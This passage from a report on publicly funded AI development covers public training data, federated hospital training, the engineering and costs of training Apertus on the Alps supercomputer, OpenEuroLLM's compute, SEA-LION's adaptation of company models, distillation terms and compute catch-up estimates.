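Governments and public institutions produce text that companies cannot easily create. Common Corpus has more than 407 billion tokens of financial, legal and administrative documents. The Common Pile includes 40 million pages of American court decisions and British parliamentary debates since 1918. Works by US federal employees are not copyrighted in the United States, so anyone may use them.

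Public ownership does not guarantee that a developer may use the data. The Apertus team found many sources of Swiss material, but only four met its standards for availability and licensing. These held about 6.8 billion tokens, mostly from court decisions, which was less than 0.05 percent of what the first models trained on. To keep the first models' pretraining neutral, the team left this material out, but it added Swiss case law for Apertus 1.5.

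A government could increase the amount of good data at little cost by putting clear licences on laws, court decisions and parliamentary records, and by paying archives to correct the errors that scanning software introduces. Companies would benefit too, so public bodies would not gain an exclusive advantage.

Scientific measurements are another strength of public bodies. Weather services and protein researchers have spent decades building archives that companies now use to train their own models. For Apertus 1.5, the Swiss team prepared and released datasets with material from NASA, the Smithsonian Institution and Switzerland's mapping agency. Such archives are valuable because experts have checked and labelled the measurements consistently, which few companies would pay to do without a product in mind.

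#### Small languages

Companies have little commercial reason to support a language with few speakers. Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language, has about 60,000 speakers and six main written varieties. The public team behind Apertus collected more than 200 million tokens of it from laws, dictionaries, Wikipedia and other sources. The team also made 46,923 post-training examples, most of which ask the model to translate words and sentences or to identify a variety. It had to create most of these examples automatically, and only 139 were question-and-answer pairs translated by people.

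Larger languages are short of training data too. Hartel and Dürr of the German company Aleph Alpha counted at most 1.94 trillion tokens in the open German datasets, fewer than they think their models need. Almost a third of that total is machine-translated from English.

European projects are using public supercomputers to generate more training text in European languages. OpenEuroLLM's *MultiSynt* (2025) announced 3 million GPU-hours on the Italian supercomputer Leonardo to create a synthetic dataset. A further award of 500,000 node-hours on a Spanish machine, where each node contains several chips, began in December 2025, according to EuroHPC JU's *MultiSynt*. Synthetic text can teach grammar and vocabulary, but text translated from English is more likely to describe American institutions than local ones. National archives and broadcasters could supply some of the missing local material.

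### Training on health records without pooling them

Hospitals have records that could help researchers study rare diseases, but privacy rules usually prevent them from putting those records in a shared dataset. Federated training lets several hospitals build one model while each keeps its records. It works in repeated rounds:

1. A coordinator sends the current model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own records for a short time.
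3. Each hospital returns the changes to the model's parameters, but no records.
4. The coordinator averages the changes, updates the model and starts the next round.

In the simplest method, a hospital's influence depends on how many records it has:

combined change = sum over hospitals of (hospital's records ÷ all records) × hospital's change

Suppose three hospitals train a shared model on 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 cases of a rare complication. Their changes to the model count for 10, 30 and 60 percent of the combined update. The final model has learned from all 10,000 cases, although no hospital has seen another's patient records.

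The records can still leak, because the changes depend on the data and an attacker who sees the changes can sometimes reconstruct details about patients. The finished model may also reveal some of the data it learned from. Klosowski (2026), in *US should help hospitals and universities build AI*, cites work by the US standards agency NIST on both risks. Hospitals can add random numbers to their changes that cancel out in the total, so the coordinator learns only the sum. This hides each hospital's contribution but does not stop the finished model from leaking data. Klosowski therefore recommends testing for leaks during training and again before anyone outside the project can use the model.

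Differences between hospitals cause further difficulties. If one hospital records a diagnosis as a code and another as free text, somebody has to convert both to a common form without seeing all the records. Patients also differ, so an update that helps a children's hospital may make the model worse for a clinic with mostly elderly patients.

Federated training is more practical for small specialised models, such as one that predicts a single complication, than for large ones. Every hospital has to send its changes to the model in each round, and for a model with 10 billion parameters these take up about 20 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Each hospital also needs enough AI chips to train a model that size on site, which few have.

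Negotiating agreements between institutions may take longer than the technical work. The partners have to decide who may stop the training if a test reveals a leak, and whether the project may keep a model after a hospital withdraws. They must also agree on who pays for staff and electricity, since a hospital that pays but cannot use the result has little reason to stay.

Klosowski proposes that the National Science Foundation use the new NAIRR operations centre to run a few shared projects with such terms in their funding agreements, and publish the costs and results before expanding. He founded a venture that works on federated training, so he has a stake in the idea, and he offers no trial results. A small public trial could test the idea by comparing the shared model with the best model each hospital could train alone.

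## Training a large model on a shared public supercomputer

Pretraining the largest Apertus model on Alps took about three months and more than 6 million GPU-hours. Training was unusually smooth, and a corrupted result forced the team to return to an earlier state only once. Most difficulties came from the machine, whose storage, network and system software had never supported a single AI job this large for so long.

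Between March and early August 2025, the Swiss team pretrained the 70-billion-parameter model and then the 8-billion-parameter one. It released both in early September.

### Machine time and cost

The usual rule gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations for the larger run. Hernández-Cano and colleagues counted each type of operation separately and got 6.74 × 10²⁴, about 7 percent more. The usual rule leaves out most of the operations in attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the ones before it.

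With 4,096 chips, the model processed 723 tokens per second per chip. The machine time follows from that speed:

15 trillion tokens ÷ 723 tokens per second ÷ 3,600 seconds = 5.8 million GPU-hours

This agrees well with the reported total of around 6 million GPU-hours. Both figures are too low for planning because they leave out failures, downtime and the slow early weeks. The team estimated that repeating the run with all the software ready would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million GPU-hours.

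| Basis | GPU-hours | Days on 2,048 chips | Days on 4,096 chips | Cost at $3 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured speed, no interruptions | 5.8 million | 117 | 59 | $17 million |
| Reported use | about 6 million | 122 | 61 | $18 million |
| Realistic plan | 8.8 million | 180 | 90 | $27 million |

A project planning a similar run should expect to lose about a third of its machine time. The Swiss team started on 2,048 chips and moved to 4,096 after 4.4 trillion tokens. At the measured speed, that schedule would take 76 days without interruptions, which fits the reported three months.

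The team did not pay these cloud prices. Isambard-AI's purchase price works out to roughly $1.60 per GPU-hour, and at that rate 6 million GPU-hours would cost just under $10 million, excluding electricity and staff.

The chips reached about 30 percent of their nominal peak speed, at the low end of the usual range for large runs. This was partly because Alps limits each chip module to 660 watts, which keeps it from reaching that peak. At 40 percent of peak, the run would have needed only 4.4 million GPU-hours.

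### One long job among many users

In each training step, every chip works on part of a batch of text, and the chips must combine their results before any can start the next step. One slow chip therefore delays thousands of others, and one failed chip stops the job. The Apertus run had more than a million steps. In the later part of the run, each batch held 16.8 million tokens and a step took about six seconds.

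Alps also runs weather and climate models and other scientific simulations, which share its network and storage. The Swiss supercomputing centre, CSCS, uses software to divide the machine into separate platforms for these different uses. The AI platform had about 1,500 nodes, each a computer with four chips. Engineers could move nodes between platforms by changing a label, but had to do so by hand. They could also update the software on the rest of Alps and delay the update on the training nodes until a convenient time.

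The centre made further exceptions to its normal rules for Apertus. It set up a separate queue for large jobs, with spare nodes to replace broken ones, and allowed a job to run for up to 48 hours. Each job queued the next one, and the scheduler signalled the program to save its work a few minutes before the time limit.

The project could not count on a fixed number of chips. Coles and colleagues mention that it had to make room for work connected with the Gordon Bell Prize, a supercomputing award, and that a storm interrupted the centre's lake-water cooling. They advise other centres to plan for such events and treat the timetable as provisional.

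The training recipe made this uncertainty easier to manage. Many developers lower the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, on a schedule whose length is fixed in advance. The Apertus team kept the rate constant for most of the run and lowered it only for the last 1.5 trillion tokens, which let them extend the run from the planned 9 trillion tokens to 15 trillion without starting again.

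### The main faults and their fixes

#### Slow shared storage

In the early weeks, training speed varied widely between jobs with identical settings, mostly because of storage. The 63 terabytes of training data were on a file system shared with other projects, whose jobs slowed down reading the data.

The team moved the data to solid-state drives, which handle many small reads well, and kept saved copies of the model on hard disks. Training speed then became much steadier, but some of the variation returned with the 8-billion-parameter model. Each chip processed about 7,000 tokens per second, nearly ten times as many as with the large model, so the job put more load on the storage even though it used fewer nodes.

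Converting the training text for Apertus to tokens took only about 60 node-hours, a trivial amount of computing, but it temporarily made the shared file system less available to other users.

#### Network congestion

Communication between chips became slower than expected as the number of nodes grew. CSCS engineers tested the communication steps in isolation and, together with the manufacturers, found that small control messages were queued behind bulk data. They changed the network software so that these messages travelled in a separate traffic class. The fix is now in the public version of the software, so other centres can use it.

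The training program also sent many small messages, each with a fixed delay. Combining them into fewer, larger ones reduced the time chips spent waiting.

#### Crashes in the operating system and drivers

Nodes often crashed during long jobs because of an error in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Linux developers had published a fix in 2022, but the newest kernel that CSCS had approved for Alps still contained the error. A public centre has good reason to upgrade kernels slowly, since each upgrade can break many other users' programs. The engineers worked around the error by changing Nvidia's driver, the software that connects the operating system to the chips.

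A second problem made GPUs run out of memory, apparently at random. On Alps, the operating system can use the GPU's memory as well as the CPU's, and it was filling the GPU's memory with copies of recently read files. The centre began clearing these copies before each job and rejected any node with less than 90 percent of its GPU memory free. Until Nvidia corrected its driver, copies could still build up during a long job.

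#### Jobs that failed to start

Some jobs crashed within moments of starting. These crashes were rare in small tests, but at full scale almost every start failed. The fault was in an Nvidia component that prepares programs for the chips at launch. Engineers fixed the fault by building a software package with a newer version of the component.

A later fault, from the reinforcement learning stage, shows how quickly rare errors become common. Two processes on a node sometimes chose the same network port, which made the job fail. The probability was about 0.6 percent at small scale and about 78 percent on 256 nodes. If each node fails independently, the expected figure is almost the same:

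1 − (1 − 0.006)²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.79

A researcher using one node would encounter this error about once in 170 attempts and might never notice it. Most academic projects are too small to reveal such errors.

### Scaling to 4,096 chips

After these repairs, training on Alps was about 80 percent as efficient with 4,096 chips as with 32, using batches of the same size. Using 128 times as many chips made training about 102 times as fast.

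The remaining 20 percent is efficiency lost by spreading the run across more chips to finish sooner. At the efficiency of the small system, the run would have needed about 4.6 million GPU-hours instead of 5.8 million, but it would have taken 16 years on 32 chips. The extra 1.2 million GPU-hours would cost about $3.5 million at cloud prices. The efficiency measurement comes from short tests, so it does not include time lost to crashes and restarts.

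### How often to save the model

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model from which training can resume. It includes the parameters and the optimizer state, which is a record of recent adjustments that the training algorithm needs. For the 70-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5, a full checkpoint takes up about 1.2 terabytes, and about 90 percent of that is optimizer state.

If a project saves too rarely, each crash destroys hours of work. If it saves too often, it wastes time on saving. The Young–Daly formula finds the best interval between the two. Let C be the training time that each checkpoint costs, M the average time between failures and T the time between checkpoints. The share of time lost is then roughly:

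C ÷ T + T ÷ (2M)

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the work lost in crashes, since on average a crash comes halfway between two checkpoints. The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives:

T = √(2 × C × M)

If saving a checkpoint takes 10 seconds and the job fails every four hours (14,400 seconds), the best interval between checkpoints is √(2 × 10 × 14,400), or about 537 seconds (nine minutes). At that interval, the project loses 3.7 percent of its time.

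Hernández-Cano and colleagues used the formula to choose an interval of 250 steps, or about 24 minutes at the measured speed. They give the inputs only as "a few seconds" for a checkpoint and "a few hours" between failures. With failures every four hours, 24 minutes would be the best interval if each checkpoint delayed training by about 70 seconds. The real delay may have been closer to 70 seconds than to a few seconds, because the program kept writing in the background after training resumed, which slowed training slightly.

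The exact checkpoint interval matters little. With the 10-second checkpoint, an interval of 24 minutes loses 5.6 percent of the time instead of 3.7 percent. Neither figure includes the time to restart a job after a crash, which does not depend on the interval. A longer interval puts less load on storage that other projects need.

### Experiments the team had no time for

The 70-billion-parameter model improved less than expected when the team lowered the learning rate at the end of training. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect that the rate had been too low throughout the run, and say the tight schedule kept them from testing other values at scale. Xu and colleagues later compared rates for Apertus 1.5 and found that twice the original value worked better. This supports the idea that public projects with a fixed allocation get worse models because they can do few trial runs, although nobody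 has measured how much a higher rate would have improved the first model.

Late in the training of the 8-billion-parameter model, the team tried to save time by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which are faster to multiply. Training sped up by 26 percent, but after 300 billion tokens the model's errors increased sharply, and the team went back to 16-bit numbers. It discarded only about 9,500 GPU-hours of work.

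Training with eight-bit numbers could have saved much more computing time, but some of the same researchers found a network design that does this stably only after the Apertus run had begun. If the larger model had gained as much speed as the small one, training it would have taken about 1.2 million fewer GPU-hours.

### What changed with Apertus 1.5

For Apertus 1.5, the team did not start again from random parameters. It continued pretraining the finished models on new text, images and audio.

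| | Apertus 1.0, 70 billion | Apertus 1.5, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random parameters | Apertus 1.0 |
| Tokens | 15 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Chips | 2,048 to 4,096 | 2,048 |
| GPU-hours | about 6 million | 1.5 million |
| GPU-hours per trillion tokens | 400,000 | 750,000 |

Version 1.5 used a quarter of the machine time of version 1.0, but almost twice as much per token. Part of the per-token difference is due to accounting, since only the version 1.5 figure includes start-up and stalls. Training also slowed from 713 tokens per second per chip in the first stage to 428 in the third. The smaller model trained on 4 trillion additional tokens and needed only about 225,000 GPU-hours on 1,024 chips.

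Continuing to train an old model also has a technical drawback. The first models had finished training at a low learning rate, and raising it again made them temporarily worse at predicting text. They recovered when the team lowered the rate at the end of the continued training.

#### Interruptions

The three main stages of the 70-billion-parameter run took 101 separate sessions, averaging about seven hours each. Some sessions ended because of failures and others because the project's reserved time ran out. Time lost to start-up, saving and stalls made the effective speed about 30 percent lower than the speed during normal training.

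For about two weeks, another project needed the whole machine during working hours, so Apertus trained only at night and on weekends. The team also ended the larger run after half the planned tokens to free its nodes for the next Apertus model. Xu and colleagues think stopping early is one reason the larger model gained little over the smaller one in understanding images and audio.

Rules meant for ordinary users also caused problems. Alps automatically deletes old files from its temporary storage, and midway through the project it deleted parts of the prepared training data, which the team could regenerate from its scripts. The team had moved other data to disks with backups to avoid deletion, but the backups made training speed uneven, so it had to move that data back to fast temporary storage. CSCS has since added a fast storage tier that keeps files longer.

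The team downloaded images from lists of URLs that included a few sites on security blacklists. After it repeatedly tried to reach those sites, internet providers blocked an IP address that it shared with other Alps users. The team stopped downloading until it had a filter, which rejected fewer than 0.01 percent of the files.

When training on 256 nodes slowed roughly tenfold after a restart, engineers found the cause more quickly because they had dealt with similar network problems in the first run. Every job now begins with a test of its nodes, so a faulty one can be removed before it delays the rest.

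#### Energy and total machine time

Xu and colleagues estimate that pretraining Apertus 1.5 used 1.1 gigawatt-hours, compared with about 5 for the first version. Both estimates assume 560 watts per chip module, but they count time differently. The 5 gigawatt-hours correspond to the realistic plan of 90 days on 4,096 chips. The 6 million GPU-hours reported for the first run would have used about 3.4 gigawatt-hours, so the saving is probably closer to threefold than fivefold.

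Pretraining both new models took about 2 million logged GPU-hours, but the project received 9 million over its whole duration. The rest went to experiments, post-training, evaluation and other work, or to reserved nodes that stood idle. A public body that applied only for the time needed for its final run would ask for far too little.

### A private developer's dedicated cluster

Companies usually train large models on clusters built for AI, where they don't share storage with scientific work such as climate modelling. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes one such run, in which Meta trained a 405-billion-parameter model on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs. The run used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly six times as many as were used to train the largest Apertus model.

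Meta's machine also failed often. Over one 54-day period, the run had 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected, or about one unexpected stop every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused roughly 78 percent of the unexpected stops. The Apertus team also reported a few hours between failures, but with at most a quarter as many chips, so Meta's system was probably several times more reliable per chip.

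The larger difference was how quickly training resumed. Meta spent more than 90 percent of the period on useful training, and only three of the interruptions needed much manual work, because software detected and handled the others. Its chips also reached 38 to 43 percent of their peak speed, compared with about 30 percent on Alps.

A dedicated cluster still has hardware failures, but its owner can automate recovery for one kind of job and keep the system unchanged for as long as necessary. This is probably not the only reason for Meta's advantage, since the company could also learn from earlier large runs. CSCS has begun to build similar tools, such as node tests and a shared collection of measurements that helps engineers find the cause of a slowdown. A public centre can adopt these tools and still serve its other users.

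### OpenEuroLLM's four machines

OpenEuroLLM uses several supercomputers, whereas the Swiss project relied on one. The consortium has 20 partners, including universities, companies and supercomputing centres, and a budget of €37.4 million, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM*. In December it won more than 10 million GPU-hours on four European supercomputers: LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy, Jupiter in Germany and MareNostrum 5 in Spain (OpenEuroLLM, 2025). Earlier that year, it had reported a separate award of 1.5 million GPU-hours on LUMI for experiments (OpenEuroLLM, 2025).

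The consortium trained Prelude 9B entirely on Leonardo with 1,024 chips. The size of the run was:

6 × 9 billion parameters × 10 trillion tokens = 5.4 × 10²³ operations

Training Prelude requires about one twelfth of the computation used in the larger Apertus run. Leonardo uses the slower A100 chips. If they ran at 30 to 40 percent of their peak speed, training would take 1.2 to 1.6 million GPU-hours, or seven to nine weeks without interruptions. The grant of 10 million GPU-hours would therefore be enough to train several models of this size.

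The largest model the consortium could train with the grant depends on how the GPU-hours are divided among the machines. Jupiter has the same type of chip as Alps, so 10 million GPU-hours there would be far more than the 5.8 million needed to repeat the 70-billion-parameter Apertus run. The same number of hours on Leonardo would complete little more than half of that run.

#### What spreading the work costs

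A single training run can't easily use all four machines at once. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the adjustments from one step take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending them to another city every six seconds would take nearly 200 gigabits per second, half the capacity of CSCS's internet connection. Methods that exchange results less often could reduce this traffic, but a consortium usually does each large run on one machine.

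The partners also have to prepare each machine separately. LUMI uses AMD chips, so programs written for Nvidia chips need changes and new tests. Many of the faults on Alps came from its mix of chips, network and drivers, so a fix there may not help on another manufacturer's machine. The data also takes up storage at every site, but OpenEuroLLM has reduced duplicate work by placing shared datasets on LUMI, Leonardo and MareNostrum 5 for all partners to read.

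A more serious loss occurs when separate projects split the computing time among competing models. Tan and colleagues cite earlier European models for single languages, such as Swedish, Finnish or Italian. Public grants paid for most of their training, but no project had enough computing power for a frontier model. OpenEuroLLM is partly an attempt to fix this by pooling the grants.

Spreading training across several supercomputers also means that work can continue on the others if one closes for maintenance, and that engineers in several countries learn to run large jobs. OpenEuroLLM's *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* describes the work of Thomas van Osch, who looks after training runs on several supercomputers from an office in Amsterdam. Someone in this kind of role can apply at least some of what they learn on one machine to the next.

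Small experiments and jobs that generate synthetic text are easy to divide among machines because they do not depend on one another, but the largest training run is harder to divide. The consortium's next model has 32 billion parameters. If it also trains on 10 trillion tokens, it will need about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations, 3.6 times as many as Prelude. That would take at least five and a half months on 1,024 of Leonardo's chips, so the consortium would do better to reserve a large block of its fastest machine for this run and move the smaller jobs elsewhere.

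## Reusing private developers' models, software and methods

AI Singapore, a publicly funded programme, used about 8,700 GPU-hours to adapt a 120-billion-parameter Nvidia model to Southeast Asian languages. Pretraining the largest Apertus model took about 700 times as many. AI Singapore could skip pretraining because Nvidia had already done it and released the weights. But it inherited Nvidia's design, including a method of splitting text into tokens that handles Tamil and Burmese poorly.

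### Four ways to obtain a model

A public body can train a model from scratch, continue pretraining an open-weight model, adapt one through post-training alone, or buy access to a model that a company runs.

| Route and public example | Computing cost at $3 per GPU-hour | Control | Transparency | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch: Apertus, 70 billion parameters | about $18 million | Design, data and all training | Nearly complete | Behind comparable open-weight models |
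| Continued training: SEA-LION v4.8, 120 billion | about $26,000 | Added data and post-training | Added stages, plus what the supplier publishes | Large gains where the original was weak |
| Light adaptation: SEA-LION v4.5, 27 billion | perhaps $3,000 to $8,000 | Post-training | Added stage, plus what the supplier publishes | Mostly that of the original model |
| Buying access: Genesis Mission teams | A fee per use, or donated credits | Instructions and documents given to the model | Very little | Can be the best available |

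The estimate for light adaptation comes from the post-training stage of SEA-LION v4.8. The dollar figures leave out trial runs, data and salaries, and these omissions matter most for the cheaper routes. The $26,000 for SEA-LION v4.8, for example, is about a fifth of an American assistant professor's annual pay.

Buying access gives researchers a strong model immediately, but the supplier can monitor their use or withdraw the model. Tan and colleagues point out that outside researchers often cannot tell which version they are testing or whether it matches the one the public uses, so an experiment may be impossible to repeat a year later. A laboratory that uses a model with open weights can keep a fixed copy.

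A laboratory that subscribes to a company's coding agent can give that company valuable training data. Tan and colleagues describe programmers who use these agents through the companies' own software. The companies can then record the programmers' instructions, code and corrections. Programmers can avoid that software by paying for each use of the model, but this costs several times as much as a subscription.

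How much a public body should reuse from private developers depends on its purpose. A group that studies how training data shapes a model needs to train from scratch so that it can control the data. A ministry that wants a Tamil assistant can start from a company's model, and one that only needs English summaries of public documents may be better off buying access to an existing model.

### Continued training in Singapore

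*SEA-LION* (2025) describes versions of SEA-LION ("Southeast Asian Languages In One Network") that AI Singapore built from Meta's and Google's models. In November 2025 the programme moved from Meta's models to Alibaba's Qwen (TechNode, 2025). By September 2026 it had also released versions of an Nvidia model.

| Version | Starting model | Supplier | Added training |
|---|---|---|---|
| v3 | Llama, 8 billion, and Gemma, 9 billion | Meta, Google | Continued pretraining and post-training |
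| v4 | Gemma 3, 27 billion | Google | about 500 billion tokens |
| v4 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | Alibaba | about 100 billion tokens |
| v4.5 | Qwen 3.6, 27 billion | Alibaba | Post-training only |
| v4.8 | Nemotron 3, 30 billion and 120 billion | Nvidia | 150 billion and 33.5 billion tokens |

*OpenSeal* (2026), a paper on another Southeast Asian model, gives token counts for version 4 that show how little training a public body has to add to a private developer's model. According to TechNode, Alibaba trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 on 36 trillion tokens, which works out to about 6.9 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly more than the largest Apertus run. AI Singapore's 100 billion extra tokens took about 1.9 × 10²² operations, or 1/360 as many.

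AI Singapore did no further pretraining for version 4.5 of SEA-LION. *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* lists two techniques, distillation and model merging. Merging combines the parameters of several versions of a model, often by averaging them.

#### How version 4.8 worked

*SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes the full training method. A model trained only on new languages can lose skills it already had, so the team mixed Southeast Asian text with worked reasoning, mathematics and code. The team also included sentence pairs in English and a regional language, in both directions, to help the model connect what it knew in English with the regional language.

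Continued pretraining used 32 Nvidia H200 chips, for 114 hours on the smaller model and 187 hours on the larger one. The first stage of post-training used 72 chips for 12 hours on the smaller model and 112 chips for 24 hours on the larger one. The team then merged each resulting model with one of Nvidia's models.

The next table compares the larger model with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super on SEA-HELM, a set of tests that AI Singapore maintains.

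| Language | Nvidia's model | SEA-LION v4.8 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 21.8 | 56.4 | 34.5 |
| Burmese | 5.0 | 31.4 | 26.4 |
| Vietnamese | 55.3 | 70.4 | 15.1 |
| Thai | 56.6 | 68.7 | 12.1 |
| Malay | 68.7 | 73.3 | 4.6 |
| Filipino | 66.9 | 71.0 | 4.1 |
| Indonesian | 70.8 | 73.1 | 2.3 |
| Average | 49.3 | 63.4 | 14.1 |

AI Singapore's model improved most in the languages where Nvidia's version was weakest. AI Singapore also built the test, but it averaged eight runs of each model, so chance is unlikely to explain gains this large.

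The smaller model improved less, from 46.9 to 51.6 on average. But its score for following instructions in Indonesian fell from 88 to 80, and its overall Thai score dropped by 0.3 points. A public body that adapts a model should therefore retest the skills it did not mean to change.

#### The inherited tokenizer

Nvidia's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, produces about five times as many tokens for Tamil, Khmer or Lao as the one in an earlier SEA-LION model. A Tamil document therefore takes up about five times as much of the model's context window (the text it can process at once), and generating Tamil takes about five times as much compute. Each billion tokens of training data also holds less Tamil text.

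More training data can't fully make up for this. AI Singapore could add Tamil tokens to the vocabulary, but it would also have to change the parameters that represent each token, and it left that for later work. OpenEuroLLM trained Prelude 9B from scratch, which let it build its own tokenizer with 256,000 entries for European languages.

### What projects that start from scratch borrow

"From scratch" means that a model's parameters start as random numbers. The design, software and some of the data may still come from companies.

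OpenEuroLLM closely followed the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen 3 for its Prelude model, including the 36 layers. Copying a proven design reduces the number of trial runs needed, which helps a team with a fixed compute allocation. Copying the architecture does not transfer anything Qwen 3 learned in training, so the consortium could still publish the data and code used to train Prelude.

The Swiss team adapted Megatron-LM, Nvidia's free software for dividing a model among many chips, and ran it in software packages based on Nvidia's. A team that borrows software still needs local experts when it departs from the standard design. Apertus uses an unusual mathematical function between its layers, and at full scale it stopped some versions of the training program from running. Coles and colleagues describe how engineers at the Swiss supercomputing centre wrote a replacement, then made it about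 20 percent faster.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues also used companies' models in Apertus's post-training. Qwen3-32B sorted more than 380,000 prompts into ideologically controversial and uncontroversial ones, so that the team could apply Swiss constitutional values to the controversial ones. Its labels matched those of human volunteers 73 percent of the time, while any two volunteers agreed with each other on only 66 percent of the items. Five Llama and Qwen models then wrote sample answers, and a scoring model built on Llama rated the answers to uncontroversial prompts.

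For Apertus 1.5, the team relied more heavily on companies' models. It collected sample answers from 24 models and used Qwen models as judges. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 80.2 to 86.1 after training on a Qwen model's judgements. Reinforcement learning with programs that check the answers took the score to 85.8.

This borrowing limits how open a "fully open" model can be. Anyone can inspect the answers that a Qwen model generated for Apertus, but not the text Qwen was trained on. The Swiss team removed websites that refuse AI crawlers from its training data, but some of their content may have reached Apertus through another developer's model.

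Companies also gain from public work. Tan and colleagues worry that volunteers and researchers who publish datasets, tests and training methods mostly help large firms, which can use this work without publishing anything in return.

### Distillation and model-written data

The simplest form of distillation requires only the stronger model's written answers, which a developer can get through a company's website. A developer that also has the model's weights can use the probabilities the model assigns to every possible next token, which carry more information than the single token it outputs.

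AI Singapore used this second kind for SEA-LION v4.8. The teacher was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 550 billion parameters. The smaller student model wrote an answer, and the teacher calculated its own probabilities at each point in that answer. Training then reduced the mismatch between the two:

mismatch = sum over possible tokens of student's probability × ln(student's probability ÷ teacher's probability)

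Suppose only two tokens are possible. The student gives the wrong one a probability of 0.6 and the right one 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The mismatch is 0.6 × ln(6) + 0.4 × ln(0.44), or about 0.75. If training moves the student to 0.2 and 0.8, the mismatch falls to about 0.04.

Because the student writes the answers, the teacher corrects mistakes the student actually makes. The drawback is that the teacher has to run throughout training. For the smaller SEA-LION model, 48 of the initial 72 chips ran the teacher and 16 did the training.

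#### Choosing when to use a teacher

Training on model-written reasoning does not help with every task. In early trials for Apertus 1.5, it raised mathematics scores by 7 to 18 points but lowered instruction-following scores by 12 to 14 points. About a quarter of the model's own reasoning degenerated into repetition.

Xu and colleagues therefore gave the model examples with written-out reasoning only where it needed them. They had an early version try each problem eight times without writing out its reasoning. If it succeeded at least once, they kept the problem in the training data with a direct answer. If it failed every time, they added a checked solution with full reasoning, often from a Moonshot, Alibaba, Google or MiniMax model. The early version solved 99 percent of the instruction-following prompts at least once, but only 12 percent of those in the largest mathematics collection.

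Models trained on other models' output can also copy its faults. One multilingual dataset contained answers that identified the assistant as EuroLLM, a different European model, so the Swiss team had other models rewrite them. A set of image captions contained fragments of the captioning model's instructions, which Apertus sometimes repeated. The team's automatic checks missed this, but the team found it by reading samples of the model's output.

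#### Contract terms

Distillation is not illegal in itself, but a supplier's terms may forbid it. Tan and colleagues note that OpenAI's terms prohibit customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. These terms do not always settle whether a university's model is a competitor. A small model that sorts medical notes hardly competes with ChatGPT, while a general assistant that companies may use commercially probably does.

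Datasets collected by others are harder to judge. The first Apertus models, for instance, were trained partly on WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. A team that downloads such a collection may never have accepted OpenAI's terms, so it is less clear whether the restriction applies to that team. A permissive licence on the dataset does not resolve this, because whoever grants it may not control every right in the text.

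Open-weight models with permissive licences are a safer source. The Apertus 1.5 team rewrote some training answers with OpenAI's GPT-OSS, an open-weight model with such a licence. The four models it used to write new reasoning examples are also open-weight. However, the strongest teacher models are usually closed. A public body should get written permission before using one, particularly if it plans to publish the data, because the supplier could then easily see where the answers came from.

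### How long a follower needs to catch up

A public body can also wait for better methods. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, a budget that is too small today will be enough later.

Most Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and the largest Apertus run took 6.3 × 10²⁴. If algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year, the Apertus budget can match a run of 10²⁶ operations after:

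ln(10²⁶ ÷ (6.3 × 10²⁴)) ÷ ln(6) = ln(16) ÷ ln(6) ≈ 1.5 years

The sixfold rate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, then modelled capability as:

capability = k × ln(training operations) + b

Here k measures how much extra computing helps, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, and it assumes that each generation shared one training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

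This estimate is very uncertain, mainly because k differed between the Llama generations. It ranges from no improvement to a 50-fold gain each year. The central estimate is ninefold for the models with the most efficient methods at each date, rather than the most capable ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of about threefold.

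| Efficiency gain per year | Years to match 10²⁶ operations | Years to match GPT-6 Astra, estimated at 9.4 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| 6-fold | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 9-fold | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 50-fold | 0.7 | 1.3 |

If efficiency did not improve, a follower with a fixed budget would never catch up. Ho and colleagues also assume that efficiency rises equally fast at every scale. If new methods help large training runs more than small ones, the follower will take longer to catch up.

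#### Access to the methods

The sixfold gain includes methods and data that companies keep secret. A public body benefits from a secret method only when the company publishes it or someone else rediscovers it, and each year of delay adds a year to the result. Some of the gain may never become available, because b also rises when a company obtains better private data.

In the calculation, both developers also start with equally good methods. If the public team's methods were only a tenth as efficient as the company's, the public team would need another 1.3 years. The Apertus team probably did start with less efficient methods, since it suspects that it trained the larger of its first models at too low a learning rate.

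Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of another model (the teacher), could shorten the wait. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because the teacher's compute would have distorted it. A public body with a suitable teacher can therefore improve faster than the formula suggests, as far as the teacher's licence allows.

#### Staff who can apply them

Published methods do not always work at a new scale. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus 1.5, doubling the original learning rate had worked better in small trials. But in the full run, text performance worsened, and the team had to discard the first stage and start again.

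Part of the problem was that the training text was spread across researchers' personal folders with no complete list, so the program had left out high-quality English web pages, mathematics and code without anyone noticing. A large company can make the same mistake, but it can usually repeat the training run sooner.

#### A moving frontier

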